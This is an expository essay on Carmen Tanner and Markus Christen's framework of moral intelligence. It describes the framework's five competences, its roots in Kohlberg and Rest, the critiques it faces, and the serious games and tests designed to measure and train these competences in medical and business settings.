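# Moral intelligence: Carmen Tanner and Markus Christen's framework of moral competences

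## Why Tanner and Christen proposed the framework, and what it draws on

The psychologist Carmen Tanner and the ethicist Markus Christen define moral intelligence as a person's capacity to process and manage moral problems. It is more a matter of skill than of belief. Two colleagues may hold the same values, yet one may be far better at noticing when those values are at stake and at acting on them under pressure. Tanner and Christen set out the idea in a chapter of *Empirically Informed Ethics*, a volume edited by Christen, van Schaik and colleagues (2014). They divided the capacity into five competences: a moral compass (the standards a person holds), moral commitment, moral sensitivity, moral problem solving and moral resoluteness. They took most of their material from some forty years of moral psychology and rearranged it to fix what they saw as the field's weak points.

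Tanner began with research on environmental awareness and sustainable consumption. In the University of Zurich's *Farewell Interview with Prof. Carmen Tanner*, she traces her interest in ethics to a stay at Northwestern University from 2000 to 2003, where she joined researchers who studied the psychology of ethical decisions. Much of her later work concerns honesty, particularly people who will not trade it for money. Christen studied philosophy alongside physics, mathematics and biology, and earned a doctorate in neuroinformatics. He then moved into the ethics of technology and into empirical ethics, which brings data about how people judge and behave into moral philosophy. According to his University of Zurich profile, *Markus Christen*, he was a visiting scholar in Darcia Narvaez's Moral Psychology Lab at the University of Notre Dame from 2011 to 2012. Narvaez's account of moral expertise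 clearly influenced the framework.

### Why rules seemed insufficient

The chapter appeared a few years after the financial crisis of 2008 and a run of corporate scandals. The usual response to a scandal is new moral content, such as a code of conduct or a set of virtues for managers. Tanner and Christen grant that content can matter a great deal, since slavery ended partly because people came to see an accepted practice as wrong. But they hold that new content is rarely enough by itself, because someone still has to recognise that a standard applies to the case at hand and then act on it.

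In the Zurich interview, Tanner said, "Rules alone are not enough." She said that regulation and controls become stricter after every major scandal, yet fraud and corruption continue. She added that heavy compliance regimes can lower job satisfaction and motivation, and that employees may stop thinking about ethics for themselves.

Misconduct that persists under stricter rules is a reason to look for a theory of moral skill, but it is weak evidence that such a theory is true, because the misconduct could equally come from poor enforcement or from bonuses that reward it. Tanner and Christen accept that ethical climate, law and incentives influence moral performance. They claim only that people in the same surroundings differ in how well they handle moral problems, and that they can improve with practice. To describe those differences, they needed a psychology of moral action, but the dominant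 theory of the previous decades had been about moral reasoning.

### Judging rightly and acting rightly

That theory was Lawrence Kohlberg's, and it built on Jean Piaget's work with children. Kohlberg gave children and adolescents short stories of moral conflict. In the best known, a man named Heinz has to decide whether to break into a drugstore for a medicine that would save his dying wife. Kohlberg was interested in how his subjects argued for a choice. He derived six stages from their arguments, which Kristin Prehn and Hauke Heekeren summarise in the same 2014 volume.

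At stage 1 a child equates right with obeying authority and escaping punishment. At stage 2 the child sees that other people have interests too, and that doing favours brings benefits in return. At stage 3 a person wants to be a "good boy or girl" in the eyes of those close to them, and at stage 4 they are concerned with law and social order. From stage 5 a person regards laws as contracts, which a majority may change for the general welfare. At stage 6 a person reasons from universal principles of justice and equal dignity.

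Someone can reason at stage 5 about the Heinz dilemma and still pad an expense claim. The evidence on how often this happens is less clear than talk of a "gap" between moral reasoning and conduct suggests. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), Augusto Blasi reviewed studies of delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He concluded that overall they seemed to support the cognitive-developmental view that moral reasoning shapes conduct, though the support needed qualifying in each area. Kupfersmid and Wonderly's paper *Moral maturity and behavior*, published the same year, is subtitled "Failure to find a link".

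The Defining Issues Test, developed by the psychologist James Rest, is a widely used measure of moral judgement. *Moral Maturation and Moral Conation* (Hannah, Avolio and May, 2011) cites an estimate from Rest's own group that the test typically explains about 20 per cent of the variance in ethical behaviour. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45, which is respectable for a single test but leaves four fifths of the variance to other factors, including measurement error. Tanner and Christen write of a "disappointing correspondence" between judgement and behaviour, a harsher verdict than Blasi's, but it is probably fairest to call the connection loose.

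Kohlberg's stages could not explain why moral reasoning is only loosely linked to behaviour, partly because he narrowed the theory to judgements about justice in response to critics. Hannah and colleagues add that his approach suits dilemmas, where the right answer is hard to find, but is little help with temptations, where people know the right answer and want something else. It also cannot distinguish between two people who reason equally well when one speaks up and the other stays silent.

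Narvaez and Lapsley (2005), in *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, challenge a deeper assumption in Kohlberg's tradition, that an action counts as moral only if an explicit moral judgement motivates it. On this view, nobody can say whether volunteering in a soup kitchen is moral conduct without knowing why the person volunteered. Narvaez and Lapsley object that people do most things without conscious deliberation, so the rule excludes most of everyday life from moral psychology. A theory that excludes unreflective behaviour is poorly suited to explaining why people behave as they do.

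### Rest's four components

Rest kept Kohlberg's interest in judgement but treated it as one of four processes that together produce moral behaviour. Suppose a bank adviser is about to sell a retired client a risky product with a high commission.

1. Moral sensitivity is the adviser's realisation that there is a moral problem here at all. It includes taking the client's point of view and imagining what would follow from each course of action, such as the loss of the client's savings.
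2. Moral judgement is the step of working out which action is right, in this case advising against the purchase.
3. Moral motivation is the weight the adviser gives to that conclusion against other values, the commission among them.
4. Moral action is carrying the decision through when the branch manager presses for the sale, and again the following week when the adviser is tired of arguing.

The four processes give a simple explanation of why good reasoners misbehave, since a failure at any one of them is enough. Bebeau, who has applied the model to the training of dentists, points out in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (2008) that even a person with a fully developed professional identity may miss a moral problem or fail to carry out an effective response.

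Rest's group criticised Kohlberg for covering only the second component of Rest's model but, as Hannah and colleagues observe, then spent most of its own effort on the same component, through the Defining Issues Test. Hannah and colleagues also criticise Rest for describing processes without explaining what makes one person better at them than another. To address this, they proposed six capacities for people in organisations, including moral courage and moral identity. Tanner and Christen proposed a similar solution three years later.

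Tanner and Christen have two further objections, both about motivation. Rest's followers tend to equate moral motivation with forming an intention after careful thought, which leaves out people who act rightly from habit or immediately. They also place motivation between judgement and action, as if it had no effect before then. Tanner and Christen expect a strongly motivated person to notice more moral problems and think harder about them, so they link motivation to perception, decision and action. Their criticism is slightly unfair to Rest, who allowed that the components influence one another. But linking motivation to all three is the main structural change they make to his model, and it explains much of what they went on to borrow.

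### Identity, habit and self-control

Blasi used moral identity to explain why some people have more moral motivation than others. People differ in how deeply moral ideas enter their understanding of themselves, and, as Bebeau summarises the view, seeing oneself as responsible links knowing the right thing to doing it. In 2002, Karl Aquino and Americus Reed gave psychologists a way to measure moral identity. Tanner and Christen treat it as one strong form of moral commitment. In support, they cite work in which Aquino, Reed and others found that a strong moral identity weakened the effect of moral disengagement, the rationalising by which people excuse their own misconduct.

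Identity can also make people less ready to act morally. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin showed in 2009 that this may happen when people have just had their good opinion of themselves confirmed, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Iliev and Medin had both worked with Tanner on protected values, but moral licensing does not appear in the 2014 chapter.

Tanner and Christen draw on Narvaez and Daniel Lapsley's idea of a moral schema, a mental structure that a person uses to interpret situations. A schema that a person uses constantly becomes "chronically accessible", which means that it comes to mind readily and the person sees situations in its terms without trying to. Narvaez and Lapsley propose that having a moral character means having chronically accessible moral schemas. Their evidence includes interviews by Anne Colby and William Damon with people of extraordinary moral commitment,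 who rarely reported agonising over what to do and said that they "just knew". Narvaez and Lapsley compare this with the trained eye of an expert in any field. The comparison has practical appeal for Tanner and Christen because people acquire expertise through practice, and they describe the contents of the moral compass as schemas for the same reason.

The concept of schemas allows the framework to include intuition, which Jonathan Haidt had made central to moral psychology in 2001. Haidt argued that moral judgements mostly arise as quick, emotionally charged reactions, and that reasoning usually follows. Tanner and Christen only partly agree. In their model, every competence can operate automatically or deliberately, depending on time pressure, workload and how far people expect to have to justify themselves. They take no position on which mode is better in general, and they still give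 reflection a role in deciding which standards deserve authority.

Tanner and Christen draw on research on self-regulation for the harder cases, where people can't rely on automatic good behaviour. Albert Bandura described a loop in which people watch their own conduct, compare it with their standards and feel pride or guilt at the result. Roy Baumeister likened self-control to a muscle that tires with use, and Tanner and Christen cite a 2009 experiment by Nicole Mead, Baumeister and others in which mentally tired people cheated more. But when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested the tiring effect across more than twenty laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect. This probably does little damage to the framework, since Tanner and Christen had already argued that highly committed people feel less temptation and so need less willpower.

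Tanner's research provides the best evidence for that argument. Protected values are those that people believe nobody should trade off against other goods, especially money. Common examples are human life, nature and honesty. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013) ran experiments that simulated business settings and let participants earn real money by misleading others. Participants who held honesty as a protected value more often gave up the money, and some refused to lie for any amount offered. In later studies listed in the University of Zurich's *Behavioral Ethics and Values*, people who held this value were also less influenced by social norms, and morally committed people were less corruptible in a bribery game.

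Participants bring their protected values with them to the laboratory, so these results compare different kinds of people and do not show that instilling such a value would make someone honest. Unlike tests of moral reasoning, however, the experiments measure how people act when honesty requires a real sacrifice.

### Earlier uses of "moral intelligence"

The term "moral intelligence" was in use by 1994, when it appeared in the title of an article that Bagchi, Srivastava and Tushir identified in *Deciphering the global research trends and significance of moral intelligence* (2024). Tanner and Christen believed that Doug Lennick and Fred Kiel had introduced it in their 2005 book on business leadership. Howard Gardner considered including a moral intelligence in his theory of multiple intelligences but decided against it, partly because moral judgements vary so much between cultures.

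In 2001 Michele Borba used the phrase "moral intelligence" in a guide to children's moral education. Her version is a set of virtues, among them empathy and conscience, each with steps for teaching it. As P2P Foundation's *Moral Intelligence* summarises the book, an adult teaches empathy by building up the child's emotional vocabulary, then sensitivity to other people's feelings, then the ability to take another point of view. These steps are instructions for the teacher and do not explain how a child who has the virtue gets from seeing a classmate in trouble to helping.

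Lennick and Kiel defined moral intelligence as the mental capacity to determine how universal human principles should apply to a person's own values, goals and actions. They worked from case studies of business leaders and named four main qualities: integrity, responsibility, compassion and forgiveness. *Why Moral Intelligence Is Good for Business*, InformIT's excerpt from their book, describes a man who had planned to hurry back to work after a family funeral. In a restaurant, he realises what the loss means to his relatives, and he rings his boss and stays. He puts compassion before ambition, but the story doesn't explain what made him see the situation differently.

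Tanner and Christen make roughly this complaint. They took the phrase "moral compass" from Lennick and Kiel but found no account of the underlying mechanisms. They define moral intelligence as "the capability to process moral information and to manage self-regulation" so as to reach desirable moral ends. Lennick and Kiel treat integrity as an ingredient of moral intelligence, whereas Tanner, in the University of Zurich's *Personal Integrity*, treats moral intelligence as the set of abilities that integrity requires. On Tanner's view, a manager who lacks integrity might have failed to notice the problem, or might have noticed it but lost the courage to act, and these failures call for different training.

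A list of virtues has the advantage of committing its author to a view of what is good. Tanner and Christen require only that a person's standards show some "orientation towards the good", and they take no position on which norms are right.

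## The five competences and how they work together

Tanner and Christen leave the choice of norms open, so their theory is mostly about what people do with the norms they already hold. In their chapter for Christen and colleagues' volume, they separate content, which the moral compass supplies, from process. In the process, people use moral sensitivity to perceive a situation, then moral problem solving to decide what to do about it, and then moral resoluteness to act. Moral commitment connects the compass to these three competences.

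At every step, people make the comparison with their own standards that Bandura described. A nurse who hears a colleague mock a patient compares the remark, and then her possible replies, with her idea of respect. Later she compares what she said with what she thinks she should have said. Emotions motivate people and also give them information, as when anger draws attention to someone else's wrongdoing. Tanner and Christen expect only moderate emotions to help in this way, since very strong ones disrupt deliberate thought.

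### What each competence involves

The moral compass contains the standards for these comparisons. It includes values, ethical principles, religious beliefs, personal goals and scripts, which are remembered routines for familiar situations. *Outlining a Serious Moral Games in Bioethics* (Christen, Faller and colleagues, 2014) restates the framework for medical training and includes both declarative knowledge (that one should ask for consent) and procedural knowledge (how to ask for it). A principle that someone endorses in a questionnaire but never thinks of at work will have little effect. Tanner and Christen expect morally intelligent people to have more complex moral schemas than others, and to see their moral values as more central to who they are.

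To act on their moral compass, people need moral commitment, which Tanner and Christen define as the willingness and ability to put moral goals first and strive for them. They expect highly committed people to seldom need willpower, but to be more ready than others to exert it in demanding situations. Commitment also affects the compass over time. People who regularly act on moral goals come to see themselves in terms of those goals, so the relevant schemas come to mind more easily.

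"Willingness and ability" covers two different things. A doctor who wants to put patients first can learn the skill of habitually keeping them in view, but it seems odd to say that a doctor who doesn't care about patients lacks a skill. In *Kompetenzorientierte Ethik-Lehre im Medizinstudium*, Kühlmeyer, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2022) adapted the five competences for German medical students, describing commitment and resoluteness as forms of willingness and the other three as abilities. For commitment at least, this is probably the more accurate description.

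Moral sensitivity (or "moral sensibility", as Christen and Faller's group call it) is the ability to recognise a moral issue. It often works by pattern matching, in which people automatically compare what they see with their standards and may feel that something is wrong before they can say what. They can also search for moral implications on purpose. Empathy and the ability to take another person's perspective help them foresee who might suffer harm. Thomas Jones argued in 1991 that people notice a moral problem more readily when its consequences are large or close at hand.

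Researchers disagree about what moral sensitivity includes. Jordan, in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, found three definitions in use: recognising a moral issue, recognising it and responding emotionally, and recognising it and considering it important. The 2014 chapter uses the first. Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues (2020), in *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business*, use the third. A manager who sees that a contract will ruin a small supplier but doesn't consider this important is morally sensitive under the 2014 definition but not under the 2020 one. The later definition may predict behaviour better, but it makes sensitivity harder to distinguish from commitment.

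Moral problem solving is the ability to find a course of action that satisfies one's moral standards and, where values conflict, reconciles them as far as possible. Tanner and Christen require only a solution that is good enough, following the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time and information look for such a solution rather than the best possible one. People first clarify the values at stake, then generate and evaluate options, and finally resolve the conflict. The order matters because Ralph Keeney's work on decision making suggests that people who start from their values think of more alternatives than people who start from the available options.

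People under time pressure don't have time to go through three steps. Gary Klein studied firefighters, pilots and military leaders who had to decide quickly, and found that experienced ones recognise the type of situation, recall the usual response and imagine carrying it out before they act. The first option they think of is usually a good one. Tanner and Christen expect moral experts to work in much the same way. But in 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman agreed that intuition becomes reliable only where the environment is regular and people get good feedback. This weakens the analogy, because a doctor who discharges a patient too early may never learn what happened to him, whereas a firefighter sees whether the fire goes out.

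Moral resoluteness is the ability to act consistently and persistently on a moral decision despite obstacles such as social pressure, a risk to one's career, or a lack of time or money. Practised responses are enough for easy cases, but difficult ones require deliberate self-control, which anticipating pride or guilt can support. In Zeppelin University's *Train your braveness!* (2021), Tanner says people can learn moral courage, and she includes in it the ability to recognise when a situation calls for courage. In the 2014 framework, that ability would belong to sensitivity, so the boundaries between the competences are not sharp. Bagchi and colleagues also think Tanner and Christen need to clarify the scope and boundaries of their concept.

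### Motivation at every step

Christen and Faller's group call commitment a "bridge" between the compass and the other competences, whereas Rest's sequence puts motivation after judgement. The two models therefore predict different results if a training course raised people's commitment and changed nothing else. On a simple reading of Rest, people would carry out more of their moral decisions but notice no more moral problems, while on Tanner and Christen's model they would also notice more problems. The evidence in the chapter does not test this directly. Tanner and her co-workers found that people with protected values paid more attention to whether harm came from an act or from a failure to act, while people who cared mainly about consequences treated the two alike. This fits the idea that commitment directs attention, but the finding comes from comparing people who already differed, and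 it mainly concerns which moral feature they attended to, rather than whether they saw a moral problem at all.

Tanner and Christen also cite Jennifer Jordan's 2009 comparison of business managers with academics, which comes closer to measuring what people notice. Given morally ambiguous stories, the managers were less likely than the academics to detect moral issues as opposed to business ones. Tanner and Christen attribute this to the managers' long practice with business problems. That is plausible, but people who choose management may have differed from academics before their careers began.

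Giving commitment such a wide role makes it hard to show that there are several competences rather than one general tendency to take morality seriously. If commitment improves perception, decision and action, people's scores on the separate competences should rise and fall together.

The link between compass and commitment also bears on a dispute in moral philosophy. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think a person could make that judgment and have no such motivation. Tanner and Christen state in a footnote that their model is neutral between the two. Internalists can accept the model even though it allows for someone with a developed compass and little commitment, because most of them grant that the motivation may be weak and that tiredness or self-interest may outweigh it. Commitment can then account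 for how strong the motivation is and how long it lasts. The two camps would disagree only about a person with a full set of moral standards and no commitment at all, and psychologists can measure differences in commitment without resolving that disagreement.

Much of this motivation need not be conscious. Gráinne Fitzsimons and John Bargh argued in 2004 that people have so little capacity for conscious self-regulation that most self-regulation has to happen automatically, and Tanner and Christen are sympathetic to this view. Researchers have since questioned some of the psychology behind this part of the framework. Tanner and Christen cite a 2006 study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which people made better complex choices after a period of unconscious thought, but a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no such advantage. Fair and Fasko (2025), in *Intelligence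 and Moral Development*, report that several neuroscientists question the division of thinking into a fast, automatic type and a slow, deliberate one. These criticisms probably don't undermine the framework, which depends only on the weaker claim that moral responses take less effort with practice.

### A junior doctor and an early discharge

An imaginary case shows how the competences work together. A consultant tells a junior doctor to send a patient home that afternoon. The patient is 79, lives alone and is recovering from pneumonia. The hospital receives a fixed payment for his stay, so each extra day costs it money.

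Saving money is a legitimate aim, and another patient may need the bed. But the junior doctor's compass also includes a duty to protect patients from avoidable harm. She sees the man grip the bed rail when he stands up, thinks to ask who will be at home tonight, and learns that nobody will. Noticing his grip and thinking to ask show her moral sensitivity, without which she would have treated the discharge as paperwork. She then considers what is at stake, including the patient's own wish to go home, before she looks for options. She could sign the form, refuse to sign it, or find out whether a home-care service can start the next morning, which would mean keeping him for one more night. She chooses the third option. The consultant is irritated and says that he has already promised the bed. She repeats her concern, offers to ring the service herself and says that she will record her assessment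 in the notes. Commitment made her look more closely at the patient, and it also makes her raise the subject again after the consultant has tried to close it.

Her conduct can fail in five ways, depending on which competence she lacks.

| Missing competence | What the junior doctor does |
|---|---|
| Moral compass | She has no standard of her own for a safe discharge, so the consultant's instruction settles the matter and she signs. |
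| Moral commitment | She knows the standard and could explain it in an exam, but her shift is nearly over and she leaves the responsibility to the consultant. |
| Moral sensitivity | She cares about her patients but sees only an administrative task, and never asks who is at home. |
| Moral problem solving | She sees the danger but can think only of signing or refusing. She refuses, the consultant signs instead, and the man goes home without help. |
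| Moral resoluteness | She works out the plan and mentions it, then drops it when the consultant sighs. |

In every row, the patient goes home that afternoon, so nobody could tell from the outcome alone what had gone wrong. A lecture on the duty of care might help the doctor who lacks a moral compass, but the one who lacks resoluteness already knows that duty. Kühlmeyer and colleagues suggest case discussions to train perception and judgement, and debates or simulations to practise carrying out a decision. They also discuss a proposal that new doctors in Germany take a public oath to strengthen their commitment.

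In *Cognitive Model of Ethical Reasoning*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg divides the path to ethical action into eight steps, and thinks people are unlikely to act ethically if they miss any of them. One step is to take personal responsibility for finding a solution. Tanner and Christen treat a sense of responsibility as part of commitment, but someone in a hierarchy can be committed without feeling responsible. For example, a junior doctor may care a great deal about the patient and still believe that the decision belongs to someone else.

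### Could a fanatic be morally intelligent?

Christen and Faller's group describe moral intelligence as the skills people need to align their behaviour with the goals they set for themselves. By that definition, an inquisitor might be highly morally intelligent. He has firm standards, notices heresy in what his neighbours take for idle talk, devises ways to root it out and persists at great risk to himself.

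Tanner and Christen's own definition is narrower. It refers to "desirable moral ends", and they describe a morally intelligent person as someone who wants to do what is good for society and for other beings, human or not. This excludes a person who knowingly pursues cruelty or gain, but it doesn't clearly exclude the inquisitor, who believes he is saving souls.

A better reply is that fanatics tend to be deficient in some of the competences themselves. Sensitivity includes empathy and seeing a situation from several points of view, and problem solving includes considering objections and divergent values. Christen and colleagues add, in the bioethics paper, that moral agents can question a moral system as well as follow it, and that justifiably rejecting a norm may be a mark of moral agency. An inquisitor who never considers the heretic's point of view is therefore deficient in at least two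 competences, even if he is brave.

This only partly solves the problem. Some fanatics understand their opponents very well and use that understanding against them. Deciding whether someone's rejection of a norm is *justified* also takes a moral standard, which the framework does not provide. Tanner and Christen offer protected values as a strong form of commitment, but the refusal to trade such values that keeps an accountant honest can also block a peace settlement in a violent political conflict. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki reported that Israeli settlers and Palestinians who regarded the disputed issues as sacred became angrier, and more supportive of violence, when a proposed peace deal included material compensation.

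It seems best to accept that a fanatic can have considerable moral intelligence in the descriptive sense, much as a bank robber can have courage. Tanner and Christen come close to conceding this when they write that the "normatively proper standards" still need to be defined. Until someone defines them, a high score on the competences is a reason to admire a person only if one also approves of that person's moral compass.

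### Intelligence, competence or practical wisdom

Kühlmeyer and colleagues doubt that "intelligence" is the right word for what ethics teachers want to develop. They draw on Johannes Hartig and Eckhard Klieme's distinction between intelligence and competence. Intelligence is a fairly stable capacity to deal with new problems without special knowledge, and psychologists explain it through basic processes such as memory and speed of perception. A competence belongs to a particular field, develops through experience in that field, and is structured by the demands of situations there. By this distinction, Tanner and Christen describe competences, as their own subtitle suggests. They expect people to improve with practice, and someone trained to notice conflicts of interest in banking may well miss a problem on a hospital ward. Bagchi and colleagues class the framework as a theory of traits, which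 fits commitment better than problem solving.

The framework raises the question of whether it only renames what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the capacity to see what a situation requires and decide well. Fair and Fasko raise this question about Sternberg's newer theory in *A Trilogy Theory of Moral Intelligence*. Sternberg defines moral intelligence as the knowledge, abilities and attitudes people need to apply universal principles of right and wrong to personal, collective and societal problems. His trilogy consists of the processes of moral intelligence, its content, and the forces in the person and the situation that affect whether it leads to action. Fair and Fasko find this very similar to practical wisdom.

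The main difference from Tanner and Christen is that Sternberg lists his principles, which include the Golden Rule, parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath. This gives him a quick answer to the problem of the fanatic, whose conduct breaks these principles. But Fair and Fasko object that he does not justify his selection. Tanner and Christen avoid that criticism by not selecting any principles, but they still face the problem of the fanatic as a result.

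The five competences overlap considerably with a modern account of practical wisdom by Kristján Kristjánsson and Blaine Fowers, which has four components. The first, perceiving what is ethically important in a situation, is nearly the same as moral sensitivity. The ability to weigh conflicting virtues resembles moral problem solving, and emotional regulation is one of the mechanisms that Tanner and Christen think underlie all the competences. The remaining component is a "blueprint", a person's understanding of what it means to live well. It resembles the moral compass, except that someone with a bad blueprint cannot be practically wise. Fair and Fasko give the example of someone who reads other people acutely in order to cheat them, the kind of person Aristotle called merely clever.

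Nothing in the four components corresponds closely to moral resoluteness. For Aristotle, wisdom is a virtue of the intellect and courage is a virtue of character, so he would need more than one concept to describe the doctor who backs down. He also ranked people who do right gladly above those who must first overcome a temptation. Tanner and Christen count both as morally intelligent, although they too expect the most committed people to feel less temptation. So their framework partly redescribes practical wisdom, adding courage and loosening the requirement that a person's ends be good. Its practical advantage is that psychologists can study whether a banker notices a conflict of interest without first agreeing on what it means to live well.

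### Skills against situations

A more damaging possibility is that skills matter little compared with circumstances. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building, past a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from results like these in 1999 that people may not have character traits of the kind that virtue ethics assumes. Tanner and Christen make the sort of claim he disputed when they expect resolute people to act consistently "across time and situations", though he was not criticising them.

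Tanner and Christen follow Bandura in treating behaviour as the joint product of person and environment. They also point out that a few people resisted in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where a scientist told participants to give another person electric shocks. "A few" understates the individual differences, since 14 of the 40 participants in the 1963 study stopped before the highest voltage. But in Milgram's later variations, changes to the setting had a larger effect than most trainers could hope to achieve with a course. Only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end when the scientist gave his orders by telephone, and just a tenth did when two other apparent participants refused to go on.

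Yet situations often work by interfering with the processes that the framework describes. Darley and Batson suspected that some of the hurried students had failed to notice that they faced an ethical decision, rather than choosing to ignore the man. That would be a lapse of moral sensitivity. Kühlmeyer and colleagues likewise warn that haste and steep hierarchies make doctors more likely to overlook what is morally important. Some skills consist of managing such pressures. Milgram's findings, for example, give the junior doctor good reason to find a colleague who shares her concern before she goes back to the consultant.

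She can do only so much in this way. Kühlmeyer and colleagues say that ethics teaching achieves nothing if a ward is so short of staff and beds that nobody could meet the standards medical students learn. They hope that where the standards are only sometimes out of reach, the gap between standards and practice will prompt doctors to change how the ward works.

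## Measuring and training the competences in people

In 2014, Christen and colleagues pointed out that without a measure of moral competence, nobody can tell whether a course has improved it. They were planning a game for medical students, which they called a serious moral game, meaning a video game that measures or trains moral competences. Courses in biomedical ethics seemed to have little effect, and the team suspected that discussing cases gave students too little practice in the skills behind moral behaviour.

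### A hospital game to score all five competences

In the 2014 design, the player controls a junior doctor who rotates through the clinics of a medium-sized city hospital and has to complete short, everyday tasks within a time limit. The player can decline some tasks, and only some involve a moral dilemma. Each task earns separate points for experience, respect from co-workers, popularity with patients and appreciation from senior staff. The hospital's official goals determine which points count most. These goals change unpredictably, for instance because of cost cuts, and the player has to decide whether to follow the new goals.

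Suppose a player has been taking time to reassure anxious patients when the hospital starts to reward speed. Continuing to reassure them now loses points, so it is some evidence of commitment and resoluteness. A player who speeds up may lack both, or may want to win.

A "hidden layer" would score all five competences from the player's behaviour. Players could view it at certain points in the game to learn, in a light-hearted way, which values they had honoured and how well they had done on the other four competences. They could discuss the results in class.

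Christen and colleagues foresaw several difficulties. Players know that nobody really gets hurt, so they may be callous just to see what happens. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's moral compass, so players might have to state their convictions, perhaps in a conversation after the game. Fair testing also conflicts with good game design. A fixed storyline gives every player the same test, but decisions mean more if they have lasting consequences. Players then end up in different situations, which makes their scores harder to compare.

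The Zurich researchers later developed *uMed: Your Choice*, a role-playing game in which an intern talks to patients, relatives and colleagues. According to the University of Zurich's *uMed* page, several degree courses have used it since 2018. The game is less ambitious than the 2014 design because it is meant to train only moral sensitivity and resoluteness, and it gives players feedback on three values (empathy, integrity and efficiency) instead of a score for each competence.

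The developers tested the value sensitivity of players and control groups before and after the game. In January 2020 it was still unclear whether *uMed* made students more sensitive to values, according to *Serious Games for Ethics Training in Medicine*, a conference report from HfH, a Zurich college for special-needs teachers. Further studies were to follow. Lecturers' continued use of the game suggests that they find it helpful, but it is weak evidence about what students learn.

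Game researchers outside the Zurich team have been cautious too. In *Design of a Serious Game for Cybersecurity Ethics Training*, Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2022) note that developers have published few serious moral games, and that there is little evidence that the theory behind them helps in designing new ones. For their own game, they found Rest's four components useful for setting learning goals. They also wanted to avoid the common design in which a moral choice takes effect as soon as the player makes it. In such a game, the junior doctor who decides to keep her patient overnight would never face the irritated consultant, so the game would not test her resoluteness.

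### Testing which values people notice

The value-sensitivity test began as a questionnaire. Ineichen, Christen and Tanner (2017), in *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, first asked 317 medical students and professionals to rate how moral they considered various values. The ratings produced three groups:

- general moral values: responsibility, honesty, loyalty and respect
- principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy, care, justice and avoiding harm
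- strategic values: performance, cost-efficiency and reputation.

The researchers included strategic values because a hospital can also have legitimate reasons to act on these. They then wrote twelve short cases and kept the five in which raters saw a balance of moral and strategic issues.

The person taking the test reads a case, which then disappears from the screen. From a list of eleven statements, one for each value, they pick those they associate with the case. The statements describe typical behaviour and don't name the values, which makes it harder to guess the respectable answer. The case then reappears, and the person distributes ten points among the chosen statements according to their importance. After five cases, the score for each group of values is:

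sensitivity = (statements chosen ÷ statements available) × (points given ÷ points available)

For example, a nurse who chose 14 of the 20 available statements about biomedical principles and gave them 28 of the 50 points would score 0.7 × 0.56, or about 0.39.

To check that the test worked, Ineichen and colleagues compared 37 nurses with 11 people from hospital management and administration. As they expected, the nurses were more sensitive to biomedical principles and the managers to strategic values. The two professions did not differ significantly on general moral values. But 30 of the nurses were women and 7 of the managers were men, and the differences between the sexes were about as large as those between the professions.

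| Average score | Nurses | Managers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical principles | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Strategic values | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

A sample of 11 managers is too small to show how much of the difference comes from the job. The two results also partly depend on each other, because each point a manager gives to cost-efficiency leaves one fewer for the other values.

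The test has no wrong answers, so someone who ticks every statement gets full marks for recognition. Ineichen and colleagues defend this scoring. They argue that seeing many values in a situation protects people from moral blindness, and that marking answers wrong would require someone to decide which perceptions are mistaken. The scoring is consistent with Tanner and Christen's neutrality about norms, but the test can't distinguish a perceptive nurse from one who sees moral issues everywhere.

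It is also not yet reliable enough to assess individuals. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items in a scale measure the same thing, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The recognition task reached that level for all three groups of values. Once the points were included, alpha was 0.74 for strategic values but only 0.51 for general moral values and 0.47 for biomedical principles. Ineichen and colleagues hoped that the test would eventually show medical staff their strengths and weaknesses, but accepted that this needs more research.

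Similar problems affect tests for business. Jordan reviewed the available measures of moral sensitivity in 2007 and, according to Ineichen and colleagues, found a great need for validated ones. Schmocker and colleagues doubted in 2020 that earlier instruments measured moral sensitivity, and offered their own. *Moral sensitivity in business* (Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues, 2023) presents the same team's revised version, on the grounds that satisfactory measures were still lacking. This matters for studies of training, because their evidence that a course works is only as reliable as the test they use.

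### The uFin experiment

The best evidence that a game can train one of the competences comes from *uFin: The Challenge*, a business game. According to the developer's page, the player investigates why a company's subsidiary on another planet is making no financial progress, collecting clues and running into personal and business problems. At the end, feedback explains how the clues will affect the restructuring of the subsidiary and how well the player has dealt with the problems. The setting suits training in moral sensitivity because the player is busy with a commercial task when moral issues come up. The team had prepared with a review of game design, *Training Moral Sensitivity Through Video Games*, in which Katsarov, Christen and colleagues assessed 20 game mechanisms on theoretical grounds for their potential to promote moral sensitivity.

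In *Educating moral sensitivity in business* (2022), Tanner, Schmocker and colleagues tested *uFin* on 345 people, who completed a questionnaire on moral sensitivity before and after playing. The researchers also tried adding metacognitive prompting, which encourages players to reflect on their own thinking, and prosocial nudging, which gently steers them towards considering others. The questionnaire and the game data both suggested that playing the game was enough to raise moral sensitivity. Neither addition improved learning, and in some cases they reduced it.

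In their summary of the experiment, Tanner and colleagues give no effect sizes and mention no group that completed both questionnaires without playing. Such a group matters because the first questionnaire may itself teach people what to look for in the second. Even a comparison with people who do nothing might make a game look better than it is. In another experiment, 257 students in three European countries either played a game about academic integrity or read an ordinary text on the subject, and both groups became more sensitive to misconduct by similar amounts. The *uFin* result is encouraging, but a rise in scores between two questionnaires cannot by itself show that the game caused the improvement or that a game works better than a good handout.

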